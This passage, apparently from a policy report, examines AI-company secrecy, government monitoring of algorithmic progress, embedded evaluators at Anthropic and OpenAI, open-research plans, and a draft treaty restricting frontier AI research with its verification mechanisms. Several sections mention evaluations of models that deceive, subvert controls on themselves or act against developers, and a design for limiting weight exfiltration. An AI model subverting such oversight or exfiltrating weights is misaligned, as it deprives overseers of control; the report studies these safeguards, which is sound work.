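### What secrecy costs

Secrecy probably slows research. Google published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. If Google had kept the design secret, OpenAI would have had to discover it or do without. Companies that hide their results also repeat each other's failed experiments. The chief executive of Iris.ai, a European AI company, warned that DeepMind's restrictions would stifle innovation, but nobody has measured the effect. People who think AI is advancing too quickly might welcome some delay.

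Secrecy also weakens outside scrutiny, though Toner argues that much of this harm is avoidable. She wants companies to disclose the results of safety tests, the goals they train models to pursue, their reasons for thinking their safeguards are adequate, and how far AI has automated their own research. Little of this would help a competitor copy a model. Companies could share more sensitive material only with the government, or with auditors who work inside the company under a confidentiality agreement.

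The automation of research is the difficult case because evidence about how AI speeds up a company's work can also show competitors how to speed up theirs. Anthropic's redactions, for example, prevented METR from publishing much of the evidence behind its November study. Auditors can therefore see a great deal but be unable to show the public why they reached their conclusions.

Secrecy also adds to the advantage of companies that are already ahead. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a "compute divide", in which a few companies and elite institutions control the chips and models that frontier research needs. Universities without these resources can still study published methods, but only if companies keep publishing them. High salaries draw researchers into the same companies, and Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI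 Brain Drain"* warns that this leaves fewer independent critics.

Stronger security could widen the divide. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars might be able to build isolated sites and vet its staff to government standards, but a start-up or a university could not. If governments allowed only organisations with that level of protection to work on the most valuable insights, very few would qualify.

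## What could governments monitor without restricting research?

Companies that keep new methods secret from rivals also keep them from governments. A government can learn more without forbidding any research, but it has to decide how closely to monitor the companies. The options range from reading what researchers publish, which is the least intrusive, to opening nearly all research to everyone as it happens.

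| Level of access | Who sees what | How often | Decision it could inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public sources | Officials read papers and test products that anyone can buy | Continuously | Which research to fund, and which uses of AI will soon need rules |
| Company reports | A government office receives figures on compute, spending and the use of AI in research | Yearly or more often | Where to set compute thresholds |
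| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts work inside a company, and the public sees an edited report | For some weeks or months, or permanently | Whether to trust a company's safety claims |
| Shared internal models | Researchers at rival companies use an unreleased model | From its first internal use | Whether an unreleased model needs more safeguards |
| Open research | Anyone can see nearly all code and experiments | Almost immediately | What an international agreement should permit |

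### Papers, benchmarks and public expertise

Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, argued for the first level. Technologies such as facial recognition and deepfakes had surprised governments, although researchers had worked on them in public for years. Officials usually called in experts after a problem had appeared, which was too slow. Whittlestone, then at Cambridge, and Clark, at Anthropic, wanted governments to measure AI progress continuously, as they do inflation or road traffic.

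Much of the data governments could monitor is already public. Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, shows which fields attract researchers. Computer vision accounted for 31.7 per cent of AI preprints on the main online archive in 2020. Benchmarks show which fields are making progress.

Paper counts and benchmark scores are more useful together. A field with few papers and fast-rising scores may deserve more money, while one with many papers and flat scores has probably hit an obstacle. Officials can also use papers to estimate how much compute each result took and, from that, which organisations can afford the largest experiments.

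Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to build this capacity themselves, perhaps hiring outsiders for some of the work. Government staff would learn to judge new technology and could reuse the same tools when priorities changed. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American government agency, had set a precedent in 2019 when it tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that many performed worse for some demographic groups than for others.

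They would also limit governments to what an ordinary customer could see, without privileged access to companies' intellectual property. In 2021 that still revealed a good deal, but the leading Western companies have since become much more secretive, so officials who count papers now learn more about universities and Chinese developers than about OpenAI or Anthropic. Officials can still test products, but only after release. An official who followed this advice in 2024 would have learned what o1 could do on the day it came out, and little about how OpenAI had trained it.

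### Indicators a government could keep

Companies could fill some of the gap by reporting figures about their research without describing their methods. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and how this affects progress and human oversight.

The measure closest to algorithmic progress is the yearly percentage fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score. Chan and colleagues would like companies to report it for both training and inference. They consider this fairly feasible, although an accurate figure might require a company to train extra models it would never sell. The measure does not show how good the best models have become and cannot separate better algorithms from better data or larger training runs.

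Percentages also hide big differences between fast rates of improvement, so a regulator would do better to ask for the factor by which the compute needed has fallen. A threefold yearly improvement cuts the compute needed by 67 per cent, a ninefold one by 89 per cent and a 60-fold one by 98 per cent. The last two percentages look similar, but after two years a developer improving ninefold a year needs 1/81 of the original compute, while one improving 60-fold a year needs 1/3,600.

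Company data could make these estimates much more reliable. Ho, Denain and colleagues, for example, had only three families of Llama models for estimating the benefit of extra compute. When planning a big training run, large developers train many models that differ only in compute, so they could supply more evidence without revealing how any of the models work.

Other measures track how much of the research AI does. Anthropic relies on its own models' ratings to estimate this, so a government would want figures that are easier to check. Chan and colleagues suggest the capital share:

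capital share = compute costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100

Suppose a company spends $6 billion a year on research compute and $2 billion on staff and everything else, so its capital share is 75 per cent. If compute spending rises to $18 billion and other spending stays the same, the share rises to 90 per cent. AI may have taken over work that people would have done, or the company may have paid for a larger training run. A breakdown of compute by use would help distinguish the two, because automating research should increase inference inside the company. Chan and colleagues also propose software that classifies what is on researchers' screens, which would show whether researchers now spend their time checking AI's work, though Chan and colleagues acknowledge that staff may object on privacy grounds.

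They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with only industry-wide totals made public. The measures they favour most are the capital share, the breakdown of compute, the part AI plays in major decisions, and incidents in which AI systems try to subvert research. These are mostly measures that few people yet study, and they don't include compute efficiency, which a regulator would most need to keep a compute threshold up to date.

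Totals conceal less about individual companies when few of them report. If only two report, each can subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other's.

A government could also keep its own record of how many months pass between a closed model first reaching a dangerous score and an open-weight model matching it. This would require private test questions, because public ones make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are, but it wouldn't require company secrets. Officials could use the record to estimate how long they have to prepare hospitals, banks or software companies for a capability that has just appeared.

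One weakness of these indicators is that most record changes that have already happened. Progress may also depend on one task that only people can do, such as choosing the direction of research. If AI took over that task, progress could speed up sharply while the indicators barely moved. Companies would also collect most of the data themselves. Chan and colleagues warn that some might understate automation for fear of government intervention, and suggest that independent outsiders check the figures.

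### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers have usually seen a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a company may use a model internally for months first, and the model could do damage in that time. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the finished model does not reveal.

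In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier company admit a permanent team of outside evaluators, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic was the first to act, announcing on 15 October that METR staff had begun work with "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). It has given six METR employees equipment, desks and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its findings and Anthropic cannot veto them, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but the company can require narrow redactions.

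OpenAI's version is more limited. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

The two pilots with OpenAI are quite narrow in scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Neither team's task is to measure algorithmic progress. Apollo secured the right to publicly explain the limits OpenAI placed on its work, so readers can judge how far to trust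 a reassuring report.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged employee-level access in September. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, is much harsher about the arrangement Anthropic was then proposing. METR shares a building with staff of AI companies, and some of its employees have close social ties to people they would assess. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that METR has too few people for the job and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR had disclosed the ties itself, which counts in its favour, but it lacks the powers of a bank supervisor, whom nobody can expel for writing an unwelcome report.

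Who pays for evaluation is a further problem. Anthropic also has an agreement with the consultancy Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture for this work, although the company says that pooled or government funding would be better. Whittlestone and Clark predicted in 2021 that if governments did not build their own capacity, companies would probably fund measurement schemes that served commercial interests.

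For now, the outsiders who see the most of frontier research work for private organisations that companies have invited in, while governments mostly read the published reports.

### What the redactions removed

METR's 2026 reports show how much of what an evaluator sees can be missing from what the public reads. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning. METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

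By contrast, in the November study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the key evidence, though METR could still state its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had negotiated the right to say when redactions affected its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were still hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

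The subject probably explains much of the difference. A report can describe a model's misbehaviour without helping a competitor build a better model, whereas evidence that a company has doubled its pace would reveal much more about how to do the same. The redactions may well have been justified, but readers have to take that on trust, since a company could give the same reason for hiding something embarrassing.

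A government could ask for the unredacted version. Officials could then check the conclusions themselves, and rivals would learn nothing as long as the government kept it secret. But each new reader might leak it, and an office holding the research secrets of every leading company would attract the strongest foreign intelligence services. A regulator with a few dozen staff would need protection at RAND's highest security level.

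### Letting everyone see the research

AI 2040, the AI Futures Project's plan to slow algorithmic progress while training runs grow, deals with this conflict by giving up most of the secrecy. It assumes a deal between the United States and China that doesn't rely on trust, so each government must be able to see how the other uses its chips. The plan also requires that model weights stay safe from theft by states and that the public keep its access to leading models.

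The AI Futures Project compares four ways of running research under such conditions.

- Under *total research transparency*, all frontier developers make their algorithms, code and documents public. Model weights and much of the training data stay secret.
- Under *filtered transparency*, researchers work with their computers inside a guarded site, where American and Chinese auditors can inspect everything. Researchers may come and go, but the auditors' reports leave only after both sides have approved them, with redactions.
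- Under *algorithmic security*, the researchers and auditors live on the site and may not leave or send information out. Finished models can still go to other data centres for customers to use.
- Under a *shutdown*, states ban AI research that needs a lot of compute, so there are no new large-scale methods to disclose.

The paper estimates that about 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak to outsiders under the first arrangement, 47 per cent under the second and 14 per cent under the third. It calls these very rough guesses, says its writers are not security experts, and gives no time frame for the leaks.

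The first figure, 67 per cent, is below 100 per cent because some progress comes from training data that would stay hidden. In Patel and Han's experiments with small models, better data accounted for about two-thirds of the total gain in logarithmic terms. If all of that gain stayed secret, only about a third of progress would leak. But the code that selects good data would be public under the plan, and a competent outsider could use it to build a similar collection, so 67 per cent is not obviously too high.

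Suppose algorithms improve threefold a year for five years, or 243-fold in total, and a covert project makes no discoveries of its own but benefits from the leaks. If the percentages refer to progress on a logarithmic scale, the project's algorithms would improve about 40-fold under total transparency, 13-fold under filtered transparency and twofold under algorithmic security.

The AI Futures Project accepts this for two main reasons. It doubts that anyone could keep algorithms secret from a determined state, since researchers can memorise many of them. It also worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects. Under secrecy, officials deciding whether a new technique is safe can consult only its developers, who have much to gain from a favourable answer. Academics and competitors can find the mistakes if the evidence is public.

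There are three other arguments for the plan. A company would have less reason to race for a better algorithm if its competitors would see it at once. Outsiders could check whether a developer had trained a hidden political loyalty into its model. Many more people could work on AI safety, because anyone could buy computing time in the research data centres and run experiments on unfinished models.

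The design is meant to protect the weights while letting everything else out. A sealed database holds the weights and other material that no person may view directly. A second database holds code, prompts and the AI systems' written reasoning, and anyone can request items from it. All outgoing data passes through a channel limited to about one megabyte a second and is copied to a public record. At that speed, smuggling out a five-terabyte model would take about two months even if nothing else used the channel, and anyone could inspect the traffic.

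The AI Futures Project admits that the plan has drawbacks. Companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them if they had to publish the results. The leading developers and much of the American government would probably oppose the plan because it would give away their advantage.

A deeper problem with monitoring research without restricting it is that the plan's main protection against leaks is to discover fewer new methods. In the same calculation, if progress slowed to 1.3-fold a year, a 67 per cent leak would improve the covert project's algorithms only 2.4-fold in five years, about as much as a 14 per cent leak at the faster pace. Total transparency is a reasonable risk under those conditions, but without the slowdown it would give every developer in the world a 40-fold improvement.

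A more modest proposal, internal model transparency, would require companies to share models instead of methods. When a company began using a model internally, it would have to let researchers at other companies use it too. An AI system that was good at AI research would then speed up everyone's work equally, so companies would have less reason to race to build one. Rivals could also test the model for dangers before its release. The United States could adopt the rule alone, and inspectors would mainly have to check that outsiders got the same model as the company's own staff.

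The proposal's advocates concede that it would probably speed up AI progress at first, by making weaker companies competitive again. A company could also charge rivals absurdly high prices or serve them a weaker version of its model. And rivals could distil the model from its answers, which would spread the capability much sooner than its developer intended.

### Does more information lead to better decisions?

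The best argument for monitoring is that uncertainty about algorithmic progress now makes almost every other policy hard to judge. On current estimates, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today could be achievable on sixteen H100s in about 18 months or in more than a decade. A government could rely on a compute cap and revise it occasionally if it expected to have ten years, but it would need to start on its defences at once if it expected to have 18 months. Even rough company data on progress in small training runs could rule out one end of that range.

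A yearly figure for compute efficiency would also make thresholds easier to update. The European Commission could use it to calculate how much compute a 2023-level model now requires, and then decide whether its threshold should still cover such models.

Publishing the figures could help rivals even if the methods stayed secret. If an official index showed one company's compute needs suddenly falling tenfold, competitors would learn that there was a new method to find, as they did when o1 was released. Delaying publication and reporting only industry-wide averages reduce this risk, but they also make the warnings later and vaguer for everyone else.

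Small groups are harder to monitor. Reporting rules and embedded evaluators apply to companies that governments already know about, yet a team with only a few chips can make a major discovery, as the transformer's inventors did. Officials who read papers and test open-weight models will notice a small team that publishes, but none of the measures described here would reveal a team that doesn't. Barnett recommends mandatory reporting of hardware, capabilities and incidents, with protection for whistleblowers, which would help governments find groups with large clusters. As methods improve, however, fewer of the groups that governments should watch will need a large cluster. Monitoring is therefore most useful as a warning while only a few large developers have a capability.

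A government may also receive the warning and do nothing. Whittlestone and Clark thought the most likely way for their own proposal to fail was that the measurement office would have no connection to decision-makers. Similarly, Anthropic and OpenAI both report how much AI contributes to their research, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that neither has proposed a level of contribution at which it would limit automation. Anthropic's threshold for the overall pace of progress is a partial exception. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings don't influence decisions about development.

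Governments could avoid some of this by deciding in advance how they would respond to a given measurement. For example, a law could require a review of a compute threshold within three months if efficiency had improved more than fivefold in a year. Whittlestone and Clark advised starting with small pilot projects that inform a decision an official already has to make. The Commission's pending review of its 10^25 threshold would suit such a pilot, since the Commission can already request information from the developers who hold the data.

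## What would restricting AI research involve, and could compliance be checked?

A government that concludes algorithms are improving too fast could impose a research restriction, a rule that bans certain research or allows it only under supervision. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed plan for one, a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks, until researchers know how to do so safely.

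All four researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours a worldwide halt. MIRI staff also wrote the main study of how to check compliance with research restrictions, and a prominent warning that governments could soon lose the option of imposing them. They acknowledge many weaknesses in their plans, but most of the detailed literature on this subject comes from one institute with a strong view of what governments should do.

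### Limits on training and chips

The draft limits compute and research together, because progress in one could make up for limits on the other.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Developers report the run in advance, use only approved methods, and need written consent from American and Chinese inspectors |
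| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, with more than 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Owning a cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only in declared facilities that inspectors monitor |

The ban on large training runs starts at about a third of the compute DeepSeek used for V3. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that threshold. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train new ones above it.

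Without the separate limit on further training, developers could keep improving existing open-weight models despite the cap. Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, six times the proposed limit. But if the compute needed fell threefold a year, the same improvement would fall within the limit in less than two years.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists are unlikely to exceed the cluster limit by accident. A cluster of that size, running low-precision arithmetic at half its top speed, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Inspectors who watched only the declared facilities would therefore miss some runs that legally need approval, but a run above the upper limit would be very slow.

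Scher and colleagues say the halt might have to last for decades. They would enforce it with sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on data centres. They accept that no government has the political will for this today.

### Which research would become illegal

The draft restricts four kinds of research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its abilities or reduce the compute it needs;
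- methods for training a model outside monitored facilities or for getting around the compute limits;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Within these areas, some research would be "controlled" and the rest prohibited. Researchers could continue controlled work if their government monitored it and made it available to an international office for review. Each country would have to prevent prohibited work, and could not fund, teach or publish it.

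The draft leaves the international office, a Research Controls division with a representative from every member country, to decide which topics belong in which category. The division could move the boundaries as the field changed, but the United States and China could each veto its decisions. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the boundaries immediately, but the change would last only 30 days unless both governments agreed to keep it.

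Research on particular applications would stay legal if it did not advance general abilities. The draft encourages work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks. The technical body could also let developers exceed the training limits when working on safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles or medical technology.

These exceptions would protect a lot of useful work, but the draft itself leaves their boundary unclear. The article on research refers to training methods, while the commentary says the prohibition must also cover better algorithms for inference. A tool such as Claude Code, which involves no further training, might therefore be legal under the article but not under the commentary.

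### Why restrict research at all?

Scher and colleagues write that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they give three reasons for doing it here.

Steady algorithmic progress is the main problem for a limit on computing hardware. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three to give the same assurance. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor consumer computers, which may be impossible and which the researchers consider morally undesirable anyway.

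Progress can also come in sudden jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery during a halt could make the limits obsolete with little warning. Such a jump would be even more dangerous if Gundlach and colleagues' much higher estimates for large runs are right.

Their last reason is that someone might find a different approach to AI that needs far less compute than deep learning, the method behind today's models. Limits on chips would do little to stop such an approach. The draft therefore allows the Research Controls division to restrict other approaches, such as AI modelled closely on the brain, if they seem likely to lead to superintelligence.

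Against the argument from steady algorithmic progress, Forethought replies that a cap on training would itself slow that progress. This reply does not apply to a new approach that works well at small scale, but such an approach is also the hardest thing to police. Scher and colleagues concede that developing one might take only a few researchers and ordinary hardware.

### How many people would inspectors have to follow?

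Restrictions on research are easier to enforce if few people can do the research. Scher and colleagues estimate the size of several overlapping groups.

| Group | Approximate size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | Common belief in the industry; the head of an Amazon AI laboratory put the number he would trust with a huge budget at under 150 |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | 5,000 | Contributor lists for six models name 2,708 people in total |
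| People who attend top AI conferences | 70,000 | Estimated attendance |
| Employees of major AI hardware companies | 1 million | Company headcounts |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | Users of online courses and software platforms |

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers tens of thousands of people a reasonable overall estimate. Two large governments could manage that number, but the ban on better chips would add many more people unless inspectors dealt with chip companies instead of individuals.

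Most of these people would probably stop if the work became illegal. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, because individuals and companies usually obey the law and investors would withdraw. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement. The website for If Anyone Builds It, a 2025 book by MIRI's leaders, says that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private, but that research would probably slow a lot if it were illegal.

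If the guess is right, even an imperfectly enforced ban could gain a lot of time. In the earlier sixteen-chip example, the wait at threefold progress a year was 5.7 years. If a ban cut research effort to 10 per cent of its previous level and progress slowed in proportion, the wait would grow to 57 years. Progress might slow by less, because large numbers of researchers duplicate each other's work. If progress slowed only to 32 per cent of its previous rate (the square root of a tenth), the wait would be about 18 years.

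### Ways to check compliance

Scher leaves open which research a treaty should ban and asks how governments could check that others were obeying it. He considers three kinds of violator: a secret state project, a well-known company that mostly follows the law, and an academic or small group acting out of conviction. His 28 mechanisms for checking compliance fall into four groups.

| Purpose | Number | Examples |
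|---|---|---|
| Finding secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants |
| Monitoring organisations that have declared themselves | 12 | Resident auditors, automated code review, review before publication |
| Checking how declared chips are used | 5 | Reviewing training code, monitoring inference |
| Stopping dangerous knowledge and models from spreading | 3 | Protecting algorithms, data and models that can do AI research |

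Five of the 28, including the whole last group, make violations less likely but do not detect them.

**Whistleblowers** can reveal a project that inspectors do not know exists. Scher suggests copying the American financial regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft treaty adds asylum for informants and their families. Whistleblowing works best against large projects. If each participant independently had a 2 per cent chance of reporting the project in a given year, a project of 100 people would have an 87 per cent chance of exposure that year, and a project of ten an 18 per cent chance. Whistleblowing fails if everyone involved believes in the project or fears the state too much to speak.

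**Interviews** would let American and Chinese officials ask researchers who used to do restricted work, or who now work in neighbouring fields, what they have done since the ban. An interview can expose work that leaves no trace in a data centre. But people can lie, and scientists have not shown that polygraphs are reliable for screening. The researcher's own government could send an observer to prevent misconduct by foreign officials, but the researcher would then find it harder to reveal a secret programme run by that government.

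**Resident auditors** would work full-time inside organisations that have the skills to break the rules. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor can compare what a company says with what its staff do each day, but can't see what happens outside that company. AI research is also harder to observe than a reactor, since a prohibited experiment may look like any other program running on a server.

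**Automated code review** would use AI to screen an organisation's code, experiment logs and research documents. The AI could report only specific findings, such as that a file contains a new training algorithm, so human inspectors would not see the organisation's other secrets. Inspectors would need proof that every relevant file was reviewed and that nobody could trick the AI. Even a fairly accurate system could also produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 5,000 researchers submit 20,000 code changes a day, two of which break the rules. A system that catches 90 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of lawful changes would produce about 100 false alarms a day and fewer than two correct ones.

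**Review before publication** would require high-risk organisations to submit their results before releasing them. It could stop a prohibited method from spreading, including one discovered by accident. However, it comes too late to prevent the research itself and does not catch work that nobody submits. Computer scientists also often share code publicly during a project, so they would have to change how they work.

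**Checks for novel methods** would have inspectors examine the code of training runs on monitored clusters for techniques unknown before the ban. A secret group might invent a method on a few hidden chips, but it would want a large cluster to make full use of the method, and nearly all large clusters would be monitored. The check fails if the group also has a large secret data centre. Inspectors would also need a record of the methods companies were keeping secret when the ban began, or they could not tell which ones were new.

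Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the best ways to find secret projects, and automated review the best way to monitor declared organisations. He ranks the mechanisms by informally judging their benefits and drawbacks rather than by trials. Governments could set up whistleblower schemes and interviews fairly easily, but much of the technology for checking how chips are used still needs years of work. He sees secret data centres as the hardest problem, and is unsure whether countries could verify research restrictions at all.

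Physical inspections might help to find such data centres, and the draft treaty allows up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But the treaty's governing council must approve each one by consensus, and at first its only members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The other could still draw conclusions from a refusal, because each government would run its own intelligence effort and receive all the data that the technical body collected. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a stronger right to have any site inspected at short notice, which the inspected country cannot refuse, but no member has ever used it.

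### Could governments lose the option?

Barnett argues that governments should keep a ban possible even if they do not want one now. His August 2026 paper lists 15 developments that would make AI harder to restrain and grades how easily governments could reverse each one.

He considers five of them almost impossible to reverse. These are continued algorithmic progress, new approaches that need less compute, the development or release of a catastrophically dangerous model, and the release of AI systems that can run and copy themselves without human help. Six more would be difficult to reverse, including the spread of chips beyond governments' ability to track them and better methods for training across many small sites. The four reversible ones are mostly political, such as lobbying by AI companies or a state's refusal to accept inspections.

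Barnett cannot say when any of these developments would go too far. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before a model is trained what it will be able to do. He therefore recommends that governments act early by tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few countries, developing ways to monitor how chips are used, requiring companies to report on AI capabilities, and beginning talks with China.

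None of these steps restricts research, and most would be useful even if governments never restricted it, so the case for them is much stronger than the case for a ban. But if governments cannot recognise the point of no return, they also cannot be sure they have not already passed it, which complicates Barnett's argument.

The draft treaty lets people run existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to speed up AI research much. Barnett assumes the same, but he counts models that substantially speed up AI research as catastrophically dangerous. METR's November findings at Anthropic suggest that some models may now fit that description, so the assumption may no longer hold.

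If current AI models can already do AI research, a treaty signed now would have to control inference as well as training, which Barnett thinks might be too difficult. Open-weight models with similar research skills could also appear within months if they continue to trail the leading closed models by as much as they do now.

### Can officials recognise dangerous research?

A ban on AI research must define what it prohibits, which is hard because researchers often do not know where their work will lead. The transformer's inventors, for example, presented it as a better way to translate text. An official applying the draft's rules might well have allowed it as research on one application. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, acknowledged that inspectors would find it hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

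The draft best addresses this problem through its list of approved methods. Under these rules, the transformer's inventors could not have used it in a run above 10^22 FLOP until the technical body had added it to the list. Officials would have to recognise an important idea only when someone wanted to use it at scale, not when it first appeared. But the inventors could have published it before then, and anyone with a few unmonitored chips could have built on it.

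Inspectors may never notice the early experiments. About half of the innovations in Barnett's earlier study needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. He argues that a group that wants to advance the frontier must also test its ideas at scale, which makes it easier to detect. Recent innovations have required increasing amounts of compute, which supports his argument, but a group that finds a method suited to small models would not need large-scale tests.

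Safety research also makes it harder to define what to restrict. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began partly as a way to make AI follow people's wishes, and it also made chatbots useful enough to sell. A rule against improving general-purpose training could have prevented its development. The draft allows safety evaluations, but evaluating a model is only part of learning how to control it. Some people who want AI to slow down still oppose a broad ban because they think safety researchers need to experiment on more capable models and could use them to help with the research.

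Scher and colleagues reply that models capable enough to solve the hardest safety problems might already be too dangerous to build. Their draft would keep the restrictions until safety researchers had, among other things, a record of solving such problems over several years. But a record based on weaker models might not show that the same methods work on superintelligence, and they do not resolve this difficulty.

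Under the AI 2040 plan for open research, governments would instead see everything first and then agree on what to ban. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay by an evaluator at METR, argues that this would make the rules and their enforcement much simpler. Officials would not have to foresee every borderline case, and researchers at rival companies could point out violations as they happened.

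Current practice is far from this level of openness. When the evaluator METR prepared its report on risks inside four companies, it had to justify each question by its connection to the risks under study, so it could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. But full openness would give secret projects most of the new methods that a ban is meant to keep from them.

### Relocation, secret programmes and AI researchers

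Researchers could move to a country outside the treaty. Barnett agrees that this would undermine a system based on tracking and interviewing them. The draft proposes denying AI chips to countries that do not join and making other work attractive to researchers. Its precedent for the second measure is a centre set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. Cutting off chips would hinder a group trying to train large models, but it would do less to stop a small group working on a new approach with ordinary computers.

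A state might also sign the treaty and continue the research in secret. Governments may refuse to open military data centres or classified research programmes to foreign inspectors, even if they have nothing to hide. Barnett points out that few people can advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit them without anyone noticing. He also notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep mistrust.

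The nuclear comparison has limits. Countries have probably built fewer nuclear weapons because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired them without joining, and North Korea withdrew and built its own. Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange, so by their standard an AI treaty with the same record would have failed, although it might have delayed the danger by many years.

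AI systems that can do research would make enforcement much harder. They are easy to copy, do not change employers or attend conferences, and cannot be relied on to report a secret project. Scher expects that once they are good enough, a secret programme will need only compute. The one advantage he sees is that monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. But inspectors can monitor only the chips they know about. If restrictions cut research effort to 10 per cent, the upper end of his guess, AI that made the remaining researchers ten times as productive would cancel out the cut.

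### What critics outside MIRI say

Independent critics have mostly attacked the goal of a halt and said less about whether inspectors could enforce one. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* (2026) calls the MIRI leaders' book an extreme proposal that would in effect outlaw promising progress. Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that the United States cannot offer the guarantees that made the nuclear treaty work, and that no sensible leader would give up advanced cybersecurity tools when attacks are already common. The second objection applies most directly to treaties against hacking tools. The MIRI draft would let countries keep their existing models but stop them from training better ones to defend themselves.

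The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, takes the dangers more seriously but proposes a less drastic response. Its August 2026 report examines a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop the means to "pace" automated AI research. IFP finds some evidence that companies are moving quickly towards full automation, but thinks it is much less clear how much this would speed up progress or what harm it would do.

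IFP would have officials specify in advance which kinds of automated research are too risky and at what threshold, in case pacing became necessary. A company that crossed the threshold would then have incentives to move staff and chips to safety research, defences or new applications of existing AI. This approach avoids a ban on ideas and would impose little burden if the dangers never appeared. But officials would still have to decide which research counts as risky, and a company might ignore the incentives if automated research was worth more to it.

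The two sides agree on developing verification technology. IFP wants the government and industry to do this now, including by building a data centre where outsiders can fully check how the chips are used. It also warns against creating a regulatory system that officials are likely to misuse. Scher is likewise concerned that a government could use some of his own mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

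## Would research controls be lawful, and what would they do to civil liberties?

The US government could probably make companies report on their AI research, but it would struggle to stop researchers from publishing their ideas. The First Amendment forbids laws abridging freedom of speech. Judges are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are government orders or licensing rules that stop speech before publication.

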